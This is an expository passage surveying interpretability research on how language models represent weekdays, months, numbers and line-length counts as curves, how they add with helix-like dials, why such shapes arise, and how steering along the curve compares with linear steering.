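Seven points on a circle form a curve only if the positions between them also represent something. Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays were at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In a late layer of Mistral, the early phrase moved towards Sunday and the late phrase towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

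*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this independently in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. It reproduced the circle, with the days in calendar order, and the small shifts, but concluded that the model treats the days as seven separate states.

The test sentences for Llama had the form "It was {time} on {day}". Of the variation in activations between hours, 99.8% was at right angles to the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, no clock time shifted a day by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size, so the shifts may have nothing to do with time.

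The model also did not seem to use the positions between weekdays on the circle. Researchers gave Llama the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day along the circle. Llama's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

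Gupta and colleagues tested whether the space between two days represents uncertainty about which day it is, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation stayed at the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre. For an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than for a definite statement. Activations from ordinary web text also left gaps between the days. The activations for a given weekday varied widely with context, but mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. When the researchers subtracted this common shift, seven clusters remained.

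The activations thus form something like the spokes of a wheel. A line along Monday's spoke contains about a seventh of all weekday activations, and the other spokes meet it only at the centre. Under the strict definition of irreducibility, this makes the feature a mixture, and so reducible. The weekday circle counts as a multidimensional feature because the researchers replaced the strict test with a score. The plane is still useful for describing how the seven days relate.

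Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) provides some evidence that it might. It reports that a model's descriptions of colour and temperature change smoothly when researchers move its activations between the averages for different values. However, the strength of this evidence depends on which layer the researchers edited, because Gupta's group found that editing weekdays changed the output smoothly in a late layer but in steps in layer 2.

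### Adding numbers on a helix

Arithmetic requires a model to combine two quantities, so it can show whether the model calculates with a curve or only reads values from it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They first looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers 0 to 99, the leading principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. To describe both patterns, the researchers modelled the activation for a number a as a linear combination of these functions:

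a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with a cosine and a sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

We can think of each period as a dial. The number 27 is at position 1 on a dial with two positions, 2 on a dial with five, 7 on a dial with ten and 27 on a dial with a hundred. The first function in the list is an ordinary number line. Combining it with one dial would give a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Combining it with all four gives a curve that uses nine coordinates for one quantity, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

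To add 35 to 27, a model could start with every dial set to 27 and turn each one forward 35 steps. The two-position dial goes from 1 to 0, the five-position dial ends back at 2, the ten-position dial goes from 7 to 2, and the hundred-position dial goes from 27 to 62. Together, the readings give 62. This is the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had already found in tiny networks trained only on modular addition.

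Waves in a model's activations do not by themselves show that the model can use circular representations of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, but a linear classifier can tell which numbers leave the same remainder when divided by a given period in only some of these models. The paper proves that a few strong waves are necessary but not sufficient for this separation.

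Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted either the real activation for the right number or an approximation of it, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They repeated the test with other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

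| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation and beats the same number of principal components. The polynomial is also a curve with nine terms but achieves only 37%, so the helix's repeating pattern matters, not just its curvature. Without its straight part, the helix reaches 6.83, which means that part contributes little.

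The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The result on the equation is the most surprising, since the model only has to repeat the number a. GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

The researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's activation separately.

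1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits for the answer.

Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the total effect of its heads, and eleven MLPs account for 95% of the total effect of its MLPs. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts when the researchers kept 1% of its neurons and fixed the rest at their averages. Replacing the inputs of the kept neurons with values computed from the helix preserved about three quarters of the performance.

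Step 3 is only partly explained. A network could compute the dial position of a sum from the positions of its parts using the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). This requires multiplication, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does it. They also found that the helix for a + b influenced the answer less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and suspected that Llama's different kind of MLP was the reason.

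### How Llama adds six months to August

Each neuron in Llama's MLP takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by moving six places around its circle of months.

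To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock.

To find where the model does the addition, the researchers searched for a small set of directions with a particular causal effect. For example, copying the activation along the directions for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month or the number of months in this way with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but they could reliably swap the answer after this layer. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and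 plain addition.

The method searches for directions that give the expected result, so success on one task would be fairly weak evidence. Moving activations between tasks is a stronger test. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Such edits worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without any edit. Copying in reverse, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. These reverse edits gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if answers with extra hundreds count as successes, and never made the model name a month.

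The second experiment also distinguishes between questions with the same answer. One month after February and three months after December are both March, but copying Llama's result into an ordinary sum gives 3 for the first question and 15 for the second. When Llama named the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", copying its result still gave the correct number (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore come from converting the number back into a month rather than from the addition.

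Llama still arranges months in a circle on the token for the starting month, as Engels and colleagues found in its predecessor. On the last token, a circle for the answer can be found reliably only from about layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues instead found dials with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these periods matches the 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours in the questions.

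The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, whose outputs point into the directions that hold the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping these 28 and setting all the other MLP neurons to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%, mostly because of sums in which both numbers were large.

Each period has its own group of neurons, which turns one dial. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2. The arrow for period 10 also points to 2 on its own dial, and the arrow for period 2 points to 0.

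On the questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends on the starting value and another that depends on the number to add. One of these neurons responds when the hour is a multiple of five and the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Multiplying the two results combines the inputs, which is the kind of operation missing from the account of GPT-J. This does not prove that Llama uses the trigonometric identity, and on plain addition both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

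Feucht and colleagues also steered the model with the dials. They fitted probes for the dials on plain addition, then used the probes to set a new sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted accordingly, but the dials had to be made ten times larger than normal, and the researchers suggest the dials alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and did not explain how Llama converts 14 into February.

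### Does a cleaner circle give better answers?

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its dials more regular. They extended the month questions to sums as high as 96. The original model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% overall. They then added a small set of weights and trained them to bring the model's activations closer to evenly spaced points on ideal circles, without using the correct answers.

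Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on answers. Ordinary training had also made the dials more regular, although it didn't explicitly train for regularity. Both results suggest a close connection between the shape and the arithmetic.

However, the connection is less direct than these results suggest. Copying only the improved dials into the original model raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying random directions had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something useful outside the dials. This fits the finding that Llama often has the right sum but fails to convert it into a month, since more regular dials for the inputs would not correct that mistake.

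### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that models learn from ordinary text. Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit on the line. It receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

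Researchers at Anthropic tested the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually put the line breaks in the right places. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for the 150 possible counts lay on a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages, and in the first three, the curve resembled a helix.

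The model builds this curve with attention heads in its first two layers. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the previous line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention left on the line break gives a rough count of the tokens in the line so far. The head in effect multiplies this count by the average token length of about four characters and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. In layer 0, each head adds a nearly straight contribution, and the contributions of several heads add up to a curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

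The model also needs the line width, which it represents along a similar curve on the line-break tokens. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the two curves. An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by transforming the activations of the current and earlier tokens and taking their dot product. A boundary head's transformation rotates the curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. If the offset were 5, a count of 45 would line up with a width of 50, and the head would attend strongly to the line break when about five characters remained, whatever the width.

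The cosine similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before this rotation and close to 1 inside the boundary head. Two straight number lines would not allow this comparison, because their dot product would be proportional to the count times the width and would keep growing with both. The rotation is the strongest evidence in the study that the model uses the extra dimensions.

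One boundary head is not enough to estimate how many characters remain on the line, since its output can be the same for 5 as for 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets to get a more precise estimate. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranks a place with a line break above one without in 91% of random pairs.

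Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses its representation of the character count. Removing the main directions of that representation made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. They also took a prompt whose current line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

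These edits show that the model uses the six dimensions and treats points on the curve as character counts, but they don't separate the effect of the bend from that of using the right six dimensions. A useful comparison would be to change the count along the linear probe's straight direction and measure how accurately the line breaks follow.

The researchers also used what they had learned to mislead the model. They inserted "@@", which marks positions in a common format for code changes, into the same prompt without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads attended to these characters as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and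 many also drew attention away from the line break.

The study gives no single figure for how much of the behaviour this mechanism explains. It also does not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of more than one token or several plausible next words.

### Do other models count in the same way?

Llama 3.1 8B seems to have a similar curve for character counts. Todd and colleagues trained its representation of this count towards an ideal helix, again without training it on the correct output. This reduced the average error in its line break positions from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the output reduced the error to 4.6, so training on the helix achieved about 70% of that improvement.

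Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B using other ordered quantities: bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They report one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns in all three models. Indentation took up two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers took up four or five without any clear order.

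The bracket result is weaker evidence for a curve than it seems. One principal component captured more than 90% of the variance, which fits a straight line at least as well as a curve. For the star ratings on a half circle, the first component captured only 78%. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 also pointed in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart. The main component may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training examples but only 53 to 57% accurate on new ones.

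Not every ordered quantity has a neat shape. Linear probes could partly predict the size of numbers, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69, but the averages did not form an ordered curve. Some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged indentation levels while keeping them in order, much as the boundary heads in Claude do. But Bassi and Tomar measured only how their edits affected a probe's accuracy, not whether the edits changed the code or text the models wrote.

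The newest model named in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, dates from 2025. The detailed account of addition in Llama comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the account of line breaks comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger models released in 2026 may well use similar curves, but they could calculate with them differently, just as GPT-J and Llama seem to differ from each other in how they add.

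## Why would a network bend a simple quantity into a curve?

GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange the months in a circle. Because these models are so different, the shared shape probably has a more general cause than how any one of them calculates. Some researchers look for the cause in how a network reads its own activations, and others in the training text or the need to fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

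### Choosing one day out of seven

At its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's output vector. Many models add no constant, or bias, to these scores. Suppose such a model represented the day of the week as a position x on a single line through the origin. Each day's score would then be x times a fixed number for that day. The day with the largest number would score highest whenever x was positive, and the day with the smallest whenever x was negative, so the other five days could never score highest.

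On a circle, each day has the highest score when the activation is at that day's angle. Suppose the seven activations are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each day's output vector points at that day's angle. A day's score is then the cosine of the angle between its output vector and the activation. With the activation at Monday, the scores are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday.

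A straight line also works if it misses the origin. For example, the days can be numbered from −3 for Monday to 3 for Sunday, with (x, 1) as the activation for position x. The second coordinate is always 1, so it can replace the missing bias. If day d has the output vector (2d, −d²), its score is 2dx − d², which is highest for the day nearest to x. The table gives the scores on both lines when the activation is at Friday, where x = 1. For the line through the origin, it uses each day's position as that day's fixed number.

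| Day | Line through the origin | Displaced line |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −3 | −15 |
| Tuesday | −2 | −8 |
| Wednesday | −1 | −3 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 1 | 1 |
| Saturday | 2 | 0 |
| Sunday | 3 | −3 |

In a real model, the activation holds many features besides the day, and whatever they have in common across contexts could supply the constant. The activations therefore don't have to curve for the output layer to pick the right day, but the seven output vectors can't all lie on a straight line. If they did, only the two days at the ends could ever get the highest score. The vectors (2d, −d²) avoid this because they lie on a parabola. Some models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so in those models the curve would also appear in the first layer.

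Most current models also rescale the final activation to a standard length before scoring it. The same day still gets the highest score, but the displaced line becomes an arc, with Thursday and Friday 45 degrees apart and Saturday and Sunday only 8. A line through the origin would collapse into two points, one for all positive positions and one for all negative ones. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes the same effect for any quantity on a scale, where an arc is enough to keep the quantity linearly readable if all its vectors have length 1.

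An arc is much simpler than the rippled curves that researchers find. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra bends let later layers compute more functions of the quantity in one linear step. On a straight line, every linear read-out rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. If a network places a star rating t at (t, t²), it can also read off 4t − t², which gives 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for ratings 0 to 4 and so picks out middling reviews. To make all polynomials up to degree p readable in this way, the researchers construct a curve in p + 2 dimensions. They offer this explanation for the bends as a working hypothesis and do not test it.

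Neither argument explains why the days appear in calendar order. Each day could get the highest probability just as easily if the days were shuffled around the circle, because their order affects only which days come second. Wurgaft and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about weekdays, it gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours, so the output probabilities also form a circle. A circle of activations in calendar order would produce this pattern, but that doesn't explain how the days came to be in that order.

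### Circles from word counts

The order could come from the text. According to Goodfire, the cycle of months leaves statistical traces in writing, and a network with limited parameters captures them efficiently by arranging the months in a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this mathematically for word embeddings, where the equations can be solved exactly.

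Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The researchers measure how far the pair departs from chance by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

M_ij is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Some of the same researchers showed in 2025 that word2vec, a standard embedding method, learns vectors whose dot products approximate M_ij as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The table of co-occurrences therefore determines the shape the vectors form, apart from rotations and reflections.

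Karkada and colleagues then assume that M_ij for a pair of months depends only on the time between them, so January and February would have the same value as July and August. They call this translation symmetry.

A smaller table shows how this produces a circle. Suppose the entry for a season with itself is 1, for two neighbouring seasons 0, and for two opposite seasons −1. If the dot products match the table, all four vectors have length 1, neighbours are perpendicular, and opposite seasons point in opposite directions. The vectors must then form a square, with its corners on a circle. They can't all lie on a straight line, because a line contains at most two points at the same distance from the origin. The same reasoning applies to any group of more than two words with this symmetry, provided the dot products match the group's table.

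With twelve months, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of the vectors are then always waves. For month m, they come in pairs:

cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

The strength of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the gap between months grows. If it falls smoothly, the slowest waves are the strongest. The first pair of waves completes one cycle a year and forms the circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

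Historical years don't wrap around, so they need a separate derivation. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. A wave of frequency k then has an amplitude of √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where σ is the gap at which co-occurrence has fallen to about 37%. The two slowest waves form an open loop, and the faster, weaker ones add ripples. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate the year, just as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. Each further wave makes the probe more precise. The theory therefore predicts that years lie on a curve and that a linear probe can still read them well.

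The researchers tested these predictions on embeddings from 3.4 million Wikipedia articles and on Gemma 2 2B, which they gave prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed a rippled curve. The comparison with Gemma is based mainly on plots, and the theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute scale. Some departures from the theory have understandable causes. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years don't fit the pattern of other years. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that the word means the month, but the theory doesn't explain how.

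Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, put numbers on the fit for months. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in how often they occurred together. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names of the months. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1.)

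Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to symmetries other than a shift along a line or around a circle. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of major and minor chords stays nearly the same if we transpose every chord or exchange major and minor by inverting them. The theory predicts two interleaved circles from this symmetry, and embeddings of the chords matched them with a similarity of 0.98. A transformer trained on chord sequences scored 0.91, but the researchers based that prediction on similarities between the model's own activations rather than co-occurrence counts, so the result shows that the activations have the symmetry but not that the music caused it. For stars and other celestial objects, whose co-occurrence should depend on the angle between them in the sky, embeddings from four astronomy books scored only 0.55.

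Karkada and colleagues also reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words contain the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The months' own entries make up only 144 of the 625 million in the co-occurrence table, and every seasonal word strengthens the yearly wave.

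This is strong evidence that seasonal vocabulary causes the circle in word embeddings. The researchers did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the evidence for language models is only that the shapes match.

### Does the circle depend on a shortage of space?

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, derive a circle of months from superposition. Like Elhage and colleagues, they trained a small network to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. Their features were real words, and each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The network had to compress this list to, for example, 1,000 numbers.

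Prieto and colleagues point out that interference between features can help when the features occur together, so it is not always noise to remove. If the direction for "December" points partly towards "Christmas", a passage containing "December" also raises the network's reading for "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. The best linear network with too few dimensions keeps the leading principal components of the data, which place the months in a circle. Prieto and colleagues' network was non-linear, but it learned the circle too.

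The circular arrangement gradually disappears as the network gets more dimensions. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it formed pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia networks, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where the Roman numerals were still in order. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that exploit correlations because they require smaller weights.

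This conflicts with the result from Karkada and colleagues, in which word embeddings with enough dimensions reproduce the whole table of co-occurrences, including the circle. Prieto's network has to recover exactly which words occurred, so separating them completely works better when it has enough dimensions. Language models are trained on a different task from either. Researchers could train models of several widths on the same text and check whether the circle shrinks as width increases.

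Prieto and colleagues also describe shapes that correlations can't explain. They trained one network on modular addition and another to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than others. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map. When the researchers kept only the map's coordinates and zeroed everything perpendicular to them, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22%. These networks formed their shapes because they needed sines, cosines or coordinates to do the task.

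The evidence favours the text as the cause of the circle of months in language models. GPT-2 has the circle even though it can't do month arithmetic, and Llama adds months using dials whose periods don't match a year. The cause is less clear for numbers. Those dials help with addition, but *Convergent Evolution* found similar waves even in simple word embeddings, which do no addition. Perhaps the waves come from the text, and models learn to use them when trained on sums.

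### Does distance along the curve match distance in the concept?

Modell and colleagues begin with the concept rather than the text. They treat it as a set of values with a distance between every two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. Each value has a vector of length 1, and they make two assumptions:

- Values and vectors correspond one to one, without jumps. A cyclic concept then forms a loop, and a scale with two ends forms an open curve.
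- For nearby values, cosine similarity falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows.

The main result is that on-manifold distance is proportional to distance within the concept, however much the curve bends. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. So if the vectors for two close values a distance d apart have a cosine similarity of about 1 − cd², the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up these small steps along the curve gives the result. The theorem doesn't cover straight-line distances between values that are far apart.

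The researchers tested this on dates and colour names in a text embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. For dates, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the fit was weaker. The years were also in order, but recent years were further apart, so the distances did not match the plain differences between years. When the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, the correlation was 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

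The result for years works better as a description of GPT-2 than as a test of the theory. Any smooth curve fits some scale, because we can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. A test would need a scale chosen in advance. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a reasonable guess at the distances, which would be hard to make for emotions. They also had to keep only a few principal components of the text embeddings, and the ones they discarded often showed clear structure.

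The uneven spacing of the years is also a problem for translation symmetry. If co-occurrence depended only on the gap between two years, every one-year step would have the same length. Karkada's Wikipedia embeddings come closer to this than GPT-2 does, perhaps because their training text differed.

The theories also differ for very small steps. If similarity falls exponentially with the gap, as Karkada and colleagues assume, the distance between close vectors grows as the square root of the gap. Dividing every step into four would then double the measured length of the curve, however small the steps already were, so the curve would have no finite length to use in Modell's theorem. This matters little for a fixed set of items such as the months, but it could matter for a continuous quantity.

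In both theories, the vectors for all the values of a concept have equal length, so three or more values cannot lie on a straight line. Layer normalisation had the same effect in the car's encoder. Equal length suits weekdays, since Monday is not a larger amount of anything than Tuesday.

### Telling neighbouring values apart

The number of characters since the last line break almost never appears in the text, so the co-occurrence of words can't directly explain the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku forms for it. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a single dimension, which can't keep 150 counts distinct enough, and 150 perpendicular dimensions, which would take up too much space.

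Bending a line into a curve lets a model put more distance between neighbouring counts. Suppose no activation may be longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart, so a little noise would confuse them. On a half circle they are 0.021 apart. If the curve also turns five times as fast in two more dimensions, and is scaled down so that each activation still has length 1, neighbours are 0.076 apart. That is more than five times as far as on the line, using only four dimensions.

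The drawback is that some distant counts become similar. In this example, counts 30 apart have a cosine similarity of about −0.1, but for counts 60 apart it rises again to 0.65, because the faster pair of dimensions has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, where a probe for one count also responded faintly to counts some distance away on either side. They call this ringing and report that a rippled curve is the best compromise in a simple physical model.

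The compromise account and the co-occurrence theory both predict ripples, but from different causes. The compromise can explain a curve for any quantity that a network has to track precisely, but it doesn't predict which values should be neighbours. For months, patterns in the text determine that. Neither account predicts that Claude's features for character counts cover wider ranges at higher counts, which makes the count less precise further along a line of text. The car's curve may have a third cause, the shape of the images themselves.

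### Shapes that form within a prompt

All these explanations concern what a network learns in training, but some shapes form while a model reads a single prompt. In 2025, Park and colleagues introduced a task that assigns unrelated words to the points of a grid and gives the model a long sequence of these words, produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. Nothing in ordinary text would place these words in a grid. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the task with a 5-by-5 grid and a 9-by-9 cylinder. By the end of the prompt, the model's activations for the words had taken on the layout of the grid or cylinder.

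The grid was also bent, roughly into part of a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the walk, which visits middle points more often than edge points. Karkada and colleagues apply their theory to a grid and find a similar distortion, in which the middle keeps its shape and the edges bend. They suggest that a language model in effect counts co-occurrences within the prompt and derives vectors from them, much as word2vec does over a whole corpus. Karkada and colleagues have not identified the attention heads or layers that would do this calculation, but other research on how transformers learn transition probabilities from a prompt makes it plausible.

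## When does a straight direction suffice for steering a language model, and when does it fail?

Steering in a straight line can work well even when a concept lies on a curve. How well it works depends on how the model's later layers process the activations along that line. The mountain car experiment provided only a few decoded pictures as evidence on this question. A language model provides more evidence because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can track those probabilities at each step along the line.

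### Steering Llama from one answer to another

Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of addition.

| Task | Typical question | Possible answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | What day is four days after Monday? | 7 | 49 |
| Months | What month is two months after January? | 12 | 84 |
| Letters | Which letter comes two after M? | 24 | 48 |
| Ages | Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob? | 91 | 909 |

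At layer 28, near the end of the network, they averaged the last token's activations over all questions with the same correct answer. They then fitted a spline through these averages, as they had for the car, but within the first 64 principal components.

They treated the model's outputs in much the same way. For each question, they added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, such as "Monday" and "monday". They put everything that was not a weekday into one extra category, so a weekday question gives eight numbers. They then averaged these numbers across questions with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which they call the behaviour manifold. It passes through the outputs the model typically produces when nobody intervenes.

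Before fitting this curve, they took the square root of every probability so they could compare outputs by Hellinger distance, as in the car experiment. This distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answer in common. An even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.54 away from certainty about either day.

The researchers then chose pairs of answers, such as Monday and Thursday, and moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they inserted the activation into 16 prompts and recorded the output probabilities. With manifold steering, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, and then Thursday. With linear steering, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together received more probability than any single answer.

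Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from natural ones using a quantity they call energy. For an output with probabilities pᵢ and a natural output with probabilities qᵢ, the overlap is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over all answers. It is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they share no answer. The energy of a step is the negative logarithm of the overlap between its output and the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, and the energy of a path is the sum over its 50 steps. The table shows these energies next to two correlations of distances between activations with distances along the behaviour manifold.

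| Task | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Energy, manifold steering | Energy, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | over 0.99 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | over 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering had lower energy in all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the energies themselves differed greatly between tasks. Spread over 50 steps, the energies for weekdays correspond to a typical overlap of 99% for manifold steering and 98% for linear steering, compared with 90% and 76% for ages. Linear steering therefore produced odd outputs along much of the path for ages, while for weekdays its outputs were either only slightly odd or odd at only a few steps.

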